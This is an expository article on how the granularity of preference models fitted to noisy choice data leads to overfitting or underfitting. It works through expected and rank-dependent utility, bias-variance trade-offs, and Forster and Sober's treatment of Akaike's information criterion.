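# Overfitting and the choice of granularity in preference models fitted to noisy data

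## Preference models, noisy choices and what granularity means

A preference model is a formal description of what a person or group prefers, and it gives a probability to each choice they might make. Economists and psychologists use such models to forecast choices and to measure traits such as risk aversion. The builder of a model sets its adjustable parameters from past choices or ratings, a step known as calibration. Those data contain noise, which is variation that would not recur if the same person faced the same choice again under the same conditions. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit the data more closely, including the noise, and therefore predict the next choice worse than a simpler model would, which is called overfitting. The builder therefore has to choose the model's granularity, meaning how many distinctions it can make between options, contexts, people or strengths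 of preference.

### From choices to parameters

Suppose a person has to choose between £10 for certain (option A) and a coin toss that pays £30 or nothing (option B). She takes A the first two times she is asked and B the third time, though neither option has changed. Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, treat such reversals as a basic feature of choice under risk that the standard deterministic theories miss. Some experimenters deliberately repeat questions. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked their subjects the same 100 questions of this kind on two occasions.

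To describe her, a model first needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to get these numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The same method works for money. Let £0 have utility 0 and £30 utility 1. If the person above is indifferent between £10 for certain and a 60% chance of £30, then £10 has utility 0.6 for her.

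The calculation relies on expected utility (EU), the model on which a gamble is worth the probability-weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes:

U(gamble) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

So U(A) is 0.6 and U(B) is 0.5, and EU alone implies that she always takes A. Her third answer refutes that. Modellers therefore add a rule that turns a difference in utility into a probability, very often the logistic choice rule:

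P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−g(U(A) − U(B))))

Stahl (2017), in *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*, calls g the precision parameter. At g = 0 a person chooses at random, and as g grows she chooses the option with the higher utility more often. If two options have equal utility, she chooses each with probability one half at any g, so most of the noise occurs in close decisions. Psychologists use the same rule, which they call softmax, for choices among several options.

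What remains is to find the values of g and the utilities that suit her answers best. The likelihood of a setting is the probability that the model, with that setting, gives to the choices she actually made. If her three answers are independent, it is P(A) × P(A) × (1 − P(A)). Over hundreds of choices such a product becomes so small that a computer may round it to zero, as Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, point out, so modellers take its logarithm and add instead of multiplying. With the utility of £10 held at 0.6, the figures are these:

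| g | P(A over B) | Likelihood of A, A, B | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | −2.08 |
| 6.9 | 0.67 | 0.148 | −1.91 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.144 | −1.94 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.043 | −3.15 |

A log-likelihood closer to zero means a closer fit. The fit is best at g = 6.9, where the model's probability equals the two-in-three frequency of her answers. Above that value, the probability the model gives her third answer falls toward zero, so the log-likelihood falls without limit.

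The gap between the best setting and pure coin-tossing is only 0.17, so three answers hardly distinguish a mild preference from none. The answers also determine only the product of g and the utility gap, so a utility of 0.7 for £10 with g at about 3.5 fits exactly as well. Repeating this one question can't separate how much she likes £10 from how erratic she is. Separating the two requires different gambles, and Hey and Orme's 100 questions were all different. The questions used four prizes, from £0 to £30. Once the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, EU has three adjustable parameters per person: g and the utilities of £10 and £20.

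Calibration also has a second meaning, which concerns the probabilities a fitted model gives. A model has good probability calibration if people make about 70% of the choices to which it gives a probability of 70%, and the match holds at other levels too. Stahl measured this on 4,000 forecasts, 50 for each of 80 people. He sorted them into 26 bins by forecast probability, compared each bin's midpoint with the share of choices that matched the forecast, and added up the squared differences, giving more weight to bins with more forecasts. A model can do well on this measure and still be nearly useless. For example, if people take the first-listed gamble half the time overall, a model that gives every choice 50% has perfect probability calibration but provides no information about any particular choice. The setting g = 6.9 also matches the observed frequency perfectly, but only on the three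 answers used to fit it.

### Expected utility and rank-dependent utility

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices for which EU fits people's answers poorly. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of $5 million in the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) cites a 1974 study in which 17 of 29 subjects did so.

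Under EU, with the utility of nothing set to zero, the safer option is better in both questions if 0.11 × u($1 million) exceeds 0.10 × u($5 million), so no choice of utilities can make the answer differ between them. Adding logistic noise does not account for the pattern Allais described either. The difference in utility is the same in both questions, so the rule gives the safer option the same probability p each time. The pattern then has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, whereas the observed share was 17 of 29, or 59%.

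Rank-dependent utility (RDEU), which the economist John Quiggin first proposed in 1982, loosens EU at this point by letting people distort probabilities. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, and let F be the chance of getting a given outcome or a worse one. The person transforms each F by a weighting function H, and an outcome's weight is the amount by which H rises at that outcome. One common form of H has a single parameter, β:

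H(F) = F^β / (F^β + (1 − F)^β)

With β = 0.5, a 10% chance of the worst outcome counts as 25%, so a gamble that pays £30 with a 90% chance and nothing otherwise is worth 0.75 instead of 0.9. A 10% chance of the best outcome also counts as 25%, which makes long shots attractive. In Allais's questions, raising the chance of winning from 99% to certainty adds about 0.09 of weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.01. If nothing has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, any utility for $1 million between roughly 0.73 and 0.96 makes both popular answers more likely than the alternatives.

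When β = 1, the function H leaves every probability unchanged and RDEU becomes EU, so EU is nested within RDEU. The best-fitting version of RDEU can therefore never have a lower log-likelihood than the best-fitting version of EU on the same data, even for a person whose only departures from EU are slips. The coin-toss question gives no information about β, because H(0.5) is 0.5 for every β. The most flexible version of RDEU that Stahl tested adds a second weighting parameter, so with four prizes it has five parameters per person, compared with three for EU.

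A value of β away from 1 is not firm evidence that someone distorts probabilities, because noise can produce the same pattern of choices. The logistic rule describes what Bhatia and Loomes call response noise, where a person compares the options by fixed utilities but sometimes answers wrongly. In what they call preference noise, the parameters vary from one moment to the next. One of their examples is a person who values a sum x at x^a, where the exponent a averages 0.9, which is mild risk aversion. She chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10. With a fixed at 0.9 and g at 1, she gambles about 43% of the time under the logistic rule. If a varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4, she gambles 53% of the time and looks like a risk-seeker, because raising a changes the difference in utility more than lowering it by the same amount.

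Bhatia and Loomes then simulated people whose probability weighting was neutral on average but fluctuated in the same way, and fitted a model that allowed only for response noise. The fitted parameter indicated overweighting of small probabilities. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, because it comes from how the model describes the noise.

### Four kinds of granularity

Moving from EU to RDEU adds parameters to the formula that values a gamble. Adding parameters can also make the utility of money finer-grained. Bhatia and Loomes's curve x^a has one parameter however many prizes there are. Stahl instead gave each prize between the worst and the best its own utility, which takes two parameters for four prizes and would take 18 for twenty. Unlike the curve, separate utilities can represent someone who cares a great deal about reaching £20 but little about anything beyond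 it.

A model can also distinguish more contexts or attributes. People often defend the Allais choices by saying that ending up with nothing is worse when one could have had a certain prize. A modeller who accepts this can list "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a separate outcome with its own, lower utility. EU then accommodates both choices without a weighting function. Two quite different refinements therefore fit the same answers, each by adding one parameter, and we cannot tell from those answers alone which is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome holds that if the context of a choice changes how a person perceives an option, the option's description should include that context. The principle is reasonable but has no obvious stopping point. A model with a new outcome for every context is consistent with anything a person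 does, and its utilities for one context cannot be used to predict choices in another.

The third kind of granularity is how many people share a set of parameters. In Hey and Orme's experiment, fitting EU with one set for everybody takes three parameters. Fitting each of the 80 subjects separately takes 240, or 400 with the five-parameter version of RDEU. The common set uses all 8,000 answers from the first sitting, while each individual's set uses only that person's 100. A model with separate parameters for groups, such as age groups, falls in between.

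The last kind of granularity is the scale on which a model records strength of preference. The coarsest useful scale is a bare ranking, such as Cardiff, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Placing Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff adds information about distances, which is needed to compare gambles. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers express only a ranking, the 5 could be replaced with a 10, and then the second gamble looks better. Surveys involve the same choice of scale, since they can ask for a verdict of good or bad or for a mark out of 100. Nobody's marks are consistent to the exact point, so part of what the longer scale records is noise.

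### How fine should the model be?

With unlimited data the problem would largely go away. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) proves that an estimate from choices between randomly drawn pairs of options converges to a person's true preference as the number of choices grows. The proof assumes that when she prefers one option to another, she picks it more than half the time, but it doesn't require knowing how often she errs or assuming a formula such as EU. The main condition on her preference is that wherever she finds one option at least as good as another, there are options very close to those two between which her preference is strict.

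The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many answers, which no experiment reaches. Subjects tire after a few hundred questions, and their preferences may change between sessions. With a finite set of answers, the modeller has to restrict the candidate preferences somehow. Chambers and colleagues note that complete indifference, a preference that makes no distinctions, is compatible with every possible choice. Wilson and Collins describe the opposite extreme, a model with one parameter per choice, each recording what the person chose. For the answers A, A, B, this model fits perfectly, with a log-likelihood of zero, but it makes no prediction about a fourth answer.

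A modeller choosing a model between these extremes needs a standard for comparison. The philosophers of science Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed predictive accuracy, the average log-likelihood per observation that a model fitted to one data set achieves on new data from the same source. Fit to the old data is not a suitable standard, because the finer of two nested models always fits those data at least as well. With 100 answers from one person, for example, the modeller would ask whether three parameters or five will better predict that person's future answers, given how changeable the person is.

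## Why a finer model fits the noise

The arithmetic of overfitting is awkward for gambles, so this example uses a simpler choice. A person drinks tea or coffee in m = 6 contexts, such as breakfast at home, the morning break at work and a café at the weekend, and a modeller records n = 10 choices in each. The coarse model assigns one probability of choosing tea to all six contexts, while the fine model assigns a separate probability to each. The coarse model is nested in the fine one, because the two are identical when the six probabilities are equal. Calibration takes one step, because the best-fitting probability is the share of tea in the relevant choices. The coarse model uses all 60 choices, and the fine model uses the 10 from each context separately.

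### The part of the gain that does not recur

Suppose the contexts make no difference, and she takes tea 60% of the time in all of them. She still won't choose tea exactly six times out of ten in every one. Typical counts might be 7, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 6, for a total of 36 out of 60. The coarse model then estimates a single probability of 0.6, which is correct, and the fine model estimates 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6.

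Because the models are nested, the fine one can't fit these 60 choices worse than the coarse one. They tie only if the six shares are identical, which happens in about one record in 2,400. Otherwise the fine model fits better, even though the differences it fits are noise. The table shows the log-likelihood and the squared error, which is the squared difference between the model's probability of tea and the actual choice, with tea counted as 1 and coffee as 0. A lower squared error is better.

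| Model | Log-likelihood, 60 old choices | Log-likelihood, 60 new choices (average) | Squared error per old choice | Squared error per new choice (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | −40.4 | −40.4 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Fine | −38.2 | −42.7 | 0.223 | 0.257 |

In the fourth context she chose tea eight times out of ten, so the fine model gives tea a probability of 80% there. Two of those eight choices were due to luck. She will choose tea six times on average in her next ten choices in that context, so the model's prediction will be 20 percentage points too high.

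If the contexts do differ, part of the gain is real. Suppose she takes tea 70% of the time in three contexts and 50% in the other three. Over many records of 60 choices, the fine model's squared error on the old choices is on average 0.029 lower than the coarse model's. Of that gain, 0.010 comes from the real difference between the contexts and recurs on new choices, while 0.019 comes from chance. On new choices, the gain from chance becomes a loss of the same size, because fitting the noise moved the fine model's probabilities away from the true ones. Its squared error on new choices is therefore 0.009 higher on average than the coarse model's.

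*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) gives a general formula for the size of this effect. If the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance σ² everywhere, the total squared error on new data exceeds the total on the old data by 2σ² × df on average, where df is the degrees of freedom of the fitting procedure. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) explains that each observation has more influence on its own fitted value in a more complex procedure. In the fine model, each choice makes up a tenth of its own fitted share, and adding up these influences over all 60 choices gives 6 degrees of freedom. In the coarse model, each choice makes up a sixtieth, which gives 1. For these models, df equals the number of adjustable parameters, and similar reasoning about log-likelihood leads to the penalty of one unit per parameter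 in Forster and Sober's account.

Counting parameters understates the gain from chance if the modeller looks at the data before deciding where to put them. In the record above, a model could give one context its own probability and let the other five share one. If the modeller chooses that context in advance, the extra parameter captures a fifth of the fine model's gain in squared error, averaged over the six possible choices. If the modeller instead picks the context with eight teas because it stands out, the parameter captures almost half. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* describes the same effect in regression. Searching every subset of variables for the best one generally gives a much more flattering fit to the old data than the lasso, a method that shrinks weights as it selects, even when both keep the same number of variables on average.

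One can also measure a model's flexibility without counting its parameters. In *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) invent rules by which people might value gambles, keep those that satisfy basic economic restrictions, generate noise-free data from each, and check how closely a model can fit the data. A model that closely fits the data from nearly all the rules would have fitted the real data well whatever people had done. They apply this method to the sums of money that people consider worth the same as a two-outcome gamble. A two-parameter version of cumulative prospect theory, a relative of RDEU, predicts those sums almost as well as the full version, but fits the invented data much less closely. The full version's extra parameters therefore mostly let it fit patterns that people don't show.

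A finer model can also fit better and predict worse without having fitted noise. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (Hess and van Cranenburgh, 2025) compares a plain logit model, which assumes everyone has the same tastes, with a mixed logit, in which tastes vary randomly across people. On records of actual choices, the mixed logit fitted better by 986 log-likelihood points. Yet it gave the choices of people outside the fitting data an average probability of 0.739, against 0.778 for the plain model. Earlier researchers had attributed results like this to overfitting, but Hess and van Cranenburgh show that the gap between fit and prediction would exist even if every parameter had its true value.

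Hess and van Cranenburgh's example has two equally common types of people, who pick the first of two options with probability 0.9 and 0.1. A model that includes the types and one that doesn't both give a probability of 0.5 for a stranger's single choice. But the first model gives a probability of 0.82 that a person makes the same choice twice, while the second gives 0.5. The finer model therefore fits much better because it captures a real resemblance between one person's choices, but this doesn't help forecast a stranger's single choice. Hess and van Cranenburgh attribute more than 90% of the gain in fit to this resemblance. The mixed logit did worse, rather than equally well, because the assumed form of the variation in tastes was wrong and fitting the resemblance distorted the estimates.

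### Bias, variance and irreducible noise

The modeller has one record, but the error to expect from a model is an average over all the records the same person might have produced. Let p be her true probability of tea in some context and p̂ the probability the model gives after fitting. Let a be the average of p̂ over all those possible records, and let y be a new choice, 1 for tea and 0 for coffee. The model's miss is then a sum of three gaps:

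y − p̂ = (y − p) + (p − a) + (a − p̂)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three products, and the products all average to zero. The gap y − p averages zero and has no connection with the old record, which removes the two products that contain it. In the last product p − a is a fixed number and a − p̂ averages zero. That leaves

average of (y − p̂)² = p(1 − p) + (p − a)² + average of (p̂ − a)²

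The term p(1 − p) is irreducible noise, the variance of a single choice. At p = 0.6 it is 0.24, even for a model with exactly the right probability. The term (p − a)² is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible records. It arises because the model cannot draw some distinction. The last term is the variance, which measures how far the noise in a particular record shifts the fitted parameters.

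Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave the best-known statement of this result in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. They called it a dilemma because the usual ways of reducing variance, such as averaging over neighbouring observations, blur real detail and so add bias. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the result for prediction in general and point out that variance is larger for predictions far from the data. For instance, a utility curve fitted to prizes of up to £30 will differ more from record to record at £300 than at £20.

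Predictive accuracy is measured here by log-likelihood rather than squared error, but a similar split holds. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (Pfau, 2025) derives an exact version with the same three terms for a large class of models that includes this one. The only change is that a becomes an average of log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of an average of probabilities. However, the log-likelihood penalty for extreme estimates has no limit. If she has tea ten times out of ten in some context, the fine model gives coffee a probability of zero there, and a single later coffee sends its log-likelihood to minus infinity. With a 60% chance of tea everywhere, nearly 4% of records contain a context with ten identical choices. The worked example below uses squared error to avoid these infinite penalties.

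Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that no such clean split exists for the share of correct predictions, which is probably the measure most people would use. On this measure, variance can reduce the error. Suppose her true probability of tea is 0.6 but a biased model gives 0.45 on average. Without any variance, the model always predicts coffee and is right 40% of the time. If noise sometimes lifts the estimate above one half, the model sometimes predicts tea and is right more often.

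### How different the contexts have to be

Now let the true probabilities differ across contexts, with an average of 0.6 and a variance of v. In the fine model, each fitted probability is the share of tea in n choices. It averages p, so the bias is zero, and its variance is p(1 − p)/n. To average this over the contexts, note that p averages 0.6 and p² averages 0.36 + v, so p(1 − p) averages 0.24 − v. The fine model's mean squared error is therefore

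fine: (0.24 − v)/n

The coarse model's fitted probability averages 0.6 in every context. Its squared bias in a given context is (p − 0.6)², and the average of that is v by definition. Because it uses all mn choices, its variance is m times smaller than the fine model's:

coarse: v + (0.24 − v)/(mn)

Both formulas leave out the irreducible noise, 0.24 − v, which is the same for both models. The table shows the results for m = 6.

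| Standard deviation of true probabilities | Fine, n = 10 | Coarse, n = 10 | Fine, n = 100 | Coarse, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0040 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 0.0238 | 0.0065 | 0.0024 | 0.0029 |
| 0.10 | 0.0230 | 0.0138 | 0.0023 | 0.0104 |
| 0.15 | 0.0218 | 0.0261 | 0.0022 | 0.0229 |
| 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.0433 | 0.0020 | 0.0403 |

Setting the two formulas equal gives the break-even point:

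v = 0.2/(n + 5/6)

At n = 10 this is 0.0185, so the coarse model predicts better if the true probabilities have a standard deviation below about 0.136. At n = 100 the standard deviation must be below about 0.045. The person who takes tea 70% of the time in half the contexts and 50% in the other half has a standard deviation of 0.10, so the coarse model predicts her choices better up to 19 choices per context, and the fine model does from 20 onwards.

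The threshold also depends on how noisy the choices are. If her average probability of tea were 0.9, a single choice would be more predictable, 0.09 would replace 0.24 in the formulas, and the threshold at n = 10 would fall from 0.136 to 0.083. The right granularity therefore depends on how much data the modeller has and how noisy the choices are, as well as how large the real differences are.

The modeller doesn't know v, and the variance of the observed shares is larger on average. It averages v plus a chance part, (5/6)(0.24 − v)/n, and the two parts are equal at the break-even point. The coarse model therefore predicts better whenever less than half of the expected variance in the observed shares is real. The record of 7, 4, 6, 8, 5 and 6 teas has a standard deviation of 0.13, all of it due to chance, but a modeller who sees 80% tea in one context and 40% in another will easily think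 of a reason for the difference. An intermediate estimate, which pulls each context's share part of the way toward the overall share, can predict better than either model.

### A false model that predicts better than a true one

For the person with probabilities of 70% and 50%, only the fine model can represent the truth, but with ten choices per context the coarse model still has the smaller error, 0.0138 against 0.0230. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) describes the same effect in linear regression, using a general condition from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007). Leaving out q variables that affect the outcome improves prediction if qσ² exceeds the sum, over all observations, of the squared part of their effect that the remaining variables cannot reproduce.

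In the tea example, the coarse model leaves out q = 5 parameters, σ² averages 0.24 − v, and the effects the model cannot reproduce add up to 6nv. The condition becomes 5(0.24 − v) > 6nv, which gives the same break-even point as before.

Shmueli lists the circumstances that favour the false model: noisy data, small omitted effects, a small sample or a narrow range in the omitted variables, and strong correlation among the variables. The tea example lacks only the correlation. If the more expensive hotels in a survey nearly always have more stars, a model with only price reproduces most of the effect of stars. It is also hard to tell from the answers how much each attribute counts separately, so a model with both has poorly determined weights.

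Better prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model is true. If EU predicted someone's next choices better than RDEU after both were fitted to 100 answers, she might still distort probabilities by an amount too small to estimate reliably from 100 answers. Shmueli quotes Hagerty and Srinivasan, who in 1991 rejected the common practice of concluding that the model with higher predictive validity is "truer". Geman and colleagues similarly find that, with a fixed amount of data, a restricted model may outperform a fully flexible one even when the restricted model cannot represent the truth.

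### Underfitting

A model can also be too coarse, a problem statisticians call underfitting. Suppose she takes tea 80% of the time in three contexts and 40% in the other three, and the modeller has 100 choices from each. The coarse model's squared error, including the irreducible noise, is 0.2397 on the old choices and 0.2403 on new ones. The fine model's figures are 0.198 and 0.202. The coarse model has barely overfitted, since its error is almost the same on new choices as on old ones, but its error is higher than the fine model's on both.

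More data won't eliminate the coarse model's error. As n grows, its mean squared error falls only toward v, here 0.04, while the fine model's falls toward zero. The coarse model's errors are also consistent: in almost every record it gives too little probability to tea in the first three contexts and too much in the others, whereas an overfitted model errs in different directions from one record to the next. Similarly, asking more people Allais's questions would not raise the 25% ceiling that EU with logistic noise puts on the popular pair of answers.

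Underfitting is easy to miss in overall figures. The coarse model would have the same error of 0.24 for someone who takes tea 60% of the time in every context, so the modeller can't tell from the error alone whether the model has missed a real difference or the choices are just noisy. Overall calibration doesn't reveal the problem either, since the model gives tea a 60% probability and she takes it 60% of the time. The modeller can detect it by breaking the choices down by context or fitting a finer model for comparison.

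Total error typically follows a U-shaped curve as granularity increases, because bias falls quickly at first while variance keeps rising. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with polynomial curves fitted to noisy points. Curves of order 1 and 2 are too stiff to follow the true relationship, while one of order 15 fits the noise. Geman and colleagues describe a method that predicts each point from the average of its k nearest neighbours. If k is the size of the whole data set, the method predicts the same value everywhere, like the coarse tea model, but if k is 1, it repeats a single noisy observation. The best k is often in between.

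*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that more data can reduce the variance and so move the low point of the U toward finer models. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a departure from this classical curve, in which some neural networks fit every data point and still predict well. The classical account holds for a model with one parameter per context and a few choices in each, but the position of the low point depends on v, which the modeller has to estimate from the same noisy choices.

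## Forster and Sober on predictive accuracy and Akaike's theorem

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proved a theorem that lets a modeller compare coarse and fine models without first estimating how much the contexts really differ. Under certain conditions, the modeller can estimate how well a fitted model will predict new data from only its number of adjustable parameters and how closely it fits the data used to fit it. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, brought the theorem to philosophers, who had long argued about why anyone should prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits better.

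### Curves and families

Forster and Sober begin with the problem of drawing a curve through scattered points. Suppose a person tastes six cups of tea, with zero to five spoonfuls of sugar, and rates each cup out of 100. A modeller then plots the ratings against the sugar. A straight line passes near the points, a parabola passes nearer, and a polynomial with six parameters passes through all of them. Forster and Sober describe a traditional view on which the modeller cannot tell from the data which kind of curve to draw, and so has to rely on prior probabilities, simplicity or a background theory.

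They divide the task into two steps. The modeller first chooses a family of curves and then finds the member of that family that fits best. "Rating = 42 + 5x", where x is the number of spoonfuls, is a single curve, and it gives a definite rating for each cup. "Rating = a + bx", with a and b left open, is the family of straight lines, which gives no rating until data fix the two parameters. Adding a term cx² produces the family of parabolas. Closeness of fit is enough to settle the second step. Simplicity matters only in the first, and its measure is k, the number of adjustable parameters in the family. (A fully specified curve has none, however much it wiggles, which is the source of what Forster and Sober call the sub-family problem.)

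Forster and Sober propose choosing a family of curves for its predictive accuracy, because choosing the family most likely to contain the true curve would not solve the first step. Every straight line is a parabola with c = 0, so if the true curve is in the family of lines, it is also in the family of parabolas. The larger family can therefore never be less probable than the smaller one, a point they use against Bayesians, who rank hypotheses by their probability.

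This aim also helps explain why scientists often decline to reject models they know to be false, a practice Sober (2002) notes in *Instrumentalism, Parsimony, and the Akaike Framework*. For example, a modeller can be sure before collecting data that nobody's taste for tea is exactly the same in every context, and still reasonably use the coarse tea model.

### How far a family is from the truth

A single curve's distance from the truth is the sum of squared differences between the curve and new data, minus the same sum for the true curve, averaged over many sets of new data. The true curve has a distance of zero. Noise keeps it from fitting the new data perfectly, but no other curve fits better on average.

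A family has no predictions of its own, so the modeller fits it to one data set and scores the best-fitting member on a second data set from the same source. The family's distance from the truth is the average score over many such pairs of data sets. This distance depends on the size of the first data set and on how noisy the data are, so a family that is far from the truth with six ratings may be close to it with sixty.

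Suppose the person's true ratings follow the curve 40 + 8x − 0.5x². She likes sugar, but each spoonful adds a little less to her rating than the one before. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 marks, so its variance σ² is 25. No straight line matches the true curve, but the closest one misses it by about 1.7 marks at most, and the squared misses over the six cups add up to 9.3.

The noise in the first set of ratings adds variance, on average σ² per adjustable parameter. The lines have two parameters, so their distance from the truth is 2 × 25 + 9.3 = 59.3. The parabolas have three, so theirs is 3 × 25 = 75. The lines are closer to the truth, even though the true curve is a parabola.

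The modeller uses the parabola that best fits one noisy set of ratings, and that curve bends partly because of the noise. People may expect the opposite result because they compare the best members of the two families, where the best parabola is always at least as close to the truth as the best line. But the modeller never gets to use that parabola. If she collects three ratings of each cup instead of one, the line's misses count three times and its distance rises to 78, while the parabolas' distance stays at 75, so the larger family becomes the better choice.

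### The theorem in two forms

In practice the modeller has one set of ratings and doesn't know the true curve, so she cannot calculate these distances. Akaike's theorem gives an estimate. Forster and Sober first state it for sums of squares:

Estimated distance of a family = (least sum of squares) + 2kσ² + constant

The least sum of squares is that of the family member that best fits the data in hand. The constant is the same for every family, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The average figures for one rating of each cup are as follows.

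| | Lines (k = 2) | Parabolas (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Least sum of squares, old ratings | 109.3 | 75 |
| Penalty, 2kσ² | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 209.3 | 225 |
| Sum of squares, new ratings | 209.3 | 225 |
| Distance from the truth | 59.3 | 75 |

The parabolas fit the old ratings better by 34.3, but the penalty for their extra parameter is 50. The totals match the average sums of squares on new ratings. Subtracting 150, the true curve's average sum of squares on six new ratings, gives the distances.

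The second form of the theorem uses log-likelihood and therefore also applies to choices:

Estimated predictive accuracy of a family = (1/N) × (log-likelihood of its best-fitting member − k)

Here N is the number of observations. The two forms agree when the noise in the ratings is normally distributed with known variance σ². The log-likelihood then equals the sum of squares divided by −2σ², plus a constant, and dividing 2kσ² by −2σ² gives −k. Statisticians usually multiply the bracket by −2, so that the lowest score is the best, and call the result the Akaike information criterion (AIC).

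The record of 60 tea and coffee choices illustrates the second form. The coarse model's log-likelihood was −40.4 with one parameter, which gives −41.4 after the penalty, or −0.69 per choice. The fine model's was −38.2 with six parameters, which gives −44.2, or −0.74 per choice. The coarse model's estimated advantage under the theorem is therefore 2.8 units. Its actual average advantage on 60 new choices was 2.3. The modeller could have chosen the right model without knowing that the contexts made no difference to this person.

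For one person's answers about gambles, the five-parameter version of RDEU has a higher estimated accuracy than three-parameter EU only if its log-likelihood is more than 2 units higher. This means the answers must be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under RDEU as under EU.

### Where the penalty of one unit per parameter comes from

A fitted model's log-likelihood on the old data overstates what it will achieve on new data. Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, splits the overstatement into three parts. Let θ₀ be the parameter value that would predict best on average, and let θ̂ be the value that fits the old data best. The three parts are:

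- on the old data, the advantage of θ̂ over θ₀, which averages k/2
- the difference between the old data and new data when θ₀ makes the predictions both times, which averages zero
- on new data, the disadvantage of θ̂ compared with θ₀, which also averages k/2

The first half-unit follows from the shape of the log-likelihood near its peak. Take one context in which a person has tea with probability 0.6, and let the modeller estimate that probability from n = 10 choices. Near the peak, the log-likelihood falls away like a parabola:

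log-likelihood at θ ≈ log-likelihood at θ̂ − ½J(θ − θ̂)²

J measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves. For a probability p estimated from n choices, J is close to n/(p(1 − p)), here 10/0.24 = 41.7. Setting θ to θ₀ shows that the fitted value's advantage over θ₀ on the old data is about ½J(θ₀ − θ̂)². The average of (θ₀ − θ̂)² is the variance of the observed share of tea, p(1 − p)/n = 0.024, which equals 1/J. The average advantage is therefore ½ × J × 1/J = ½ for any p and n.

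On new data, the average log-likelihood has the same curvature but peaks at θ₀, so the fitted value is off the peak by the same distance and loses another half-unit on average. With k parameters, the modeller can re-express them as k combinations whose errors are independent. Each combination contributes two half-units, so the total is k.

In the context where the person had tea eight times out of ten, the fitted probability of 0.8 scores 0.9 units higher than the true 0.6 on the old choices and 1.0 lower on ten new ones. Across all six contexts, the fine model scores 2.1 higher than the true probabilities on the old choices and 2.3 lower on new ones. Under the theory, the gain and the loss each average 3, so this record contained slightly less misleading noise than usual.

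The penalty is therefore twice the expected loss in accuracy from estimating the parameters. Using θ̂ instead of θ₀ lowers the log-likelihood of new data by k/2 on average, and the other k/2 corrects for θ̂ fitting the old data better than θ₀ does, because it was estimated from them. A modeller should therefore expect a small improvement in fit, half a unit of log-likelihood on average, even from an extra parameter with no real effect.

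The middle part of Kitagawa's split averages zero, but it varies more between data sets as they get larger. For the 60 tea choices, its standard deviation is about 1.5 units, so the estimate of a single model's accuracy can be far from the true value. A comparison between two models fitted to the same choices is more reliable because they share most of this variation. In the tea example they share all of it, since the best probability is 0.6 in every context for both.

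### What the theorem assumes

Forster and Sober list the assumptions behind Akaike's theorem in their Appendix A. The old and new data have to come from the same source, with the same true relationship and the same noise. The parameter estimates have to be roughly normally distributed over many hypothetical repetitions of the experiment. The sample also has to be large enough for the log-likelihood to have the parabolic shape the derivation relies on.

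The first assumption is a version of the idea that nature is uniform, and any such theorem needs something like it. For preferences, it excludes a person whose tastes change between sittings. It also excludes new questions unlike the old ones. For example, an estimate from gambles for up to £30 does not measure accuracy on gambles for £300, even if the person's preferences are stable.

Akaike's theorem requires a large sample, which already causes some trouble at ten choices per context. Excluding the few records in which the fine model risks an infinite loss, it gains about 3.0 units on the old choices and loses about 3.4 on new ones. The total of 6.4 is close to the penalty of 6, but the theorem does not account for the infinite losses.

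Kitagawa measured how far the true correction departs from k in a simpler case. He repeatedly generated data and fitted a normal distribution with two parameters, its mean and its variance, so the theorem's penalty is 2. The data came from a normal distribution in one set of simulations and, in the other, from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and produces extreme values more often.

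| Observations | True correction, normal data | True correction, Laplace data |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.27 | 3.87 |
| 100 | 2.06 | 3.57 |
| 400 | 2.02 | 3.52 |
| 1,600 | 2.01 | 3.50 |

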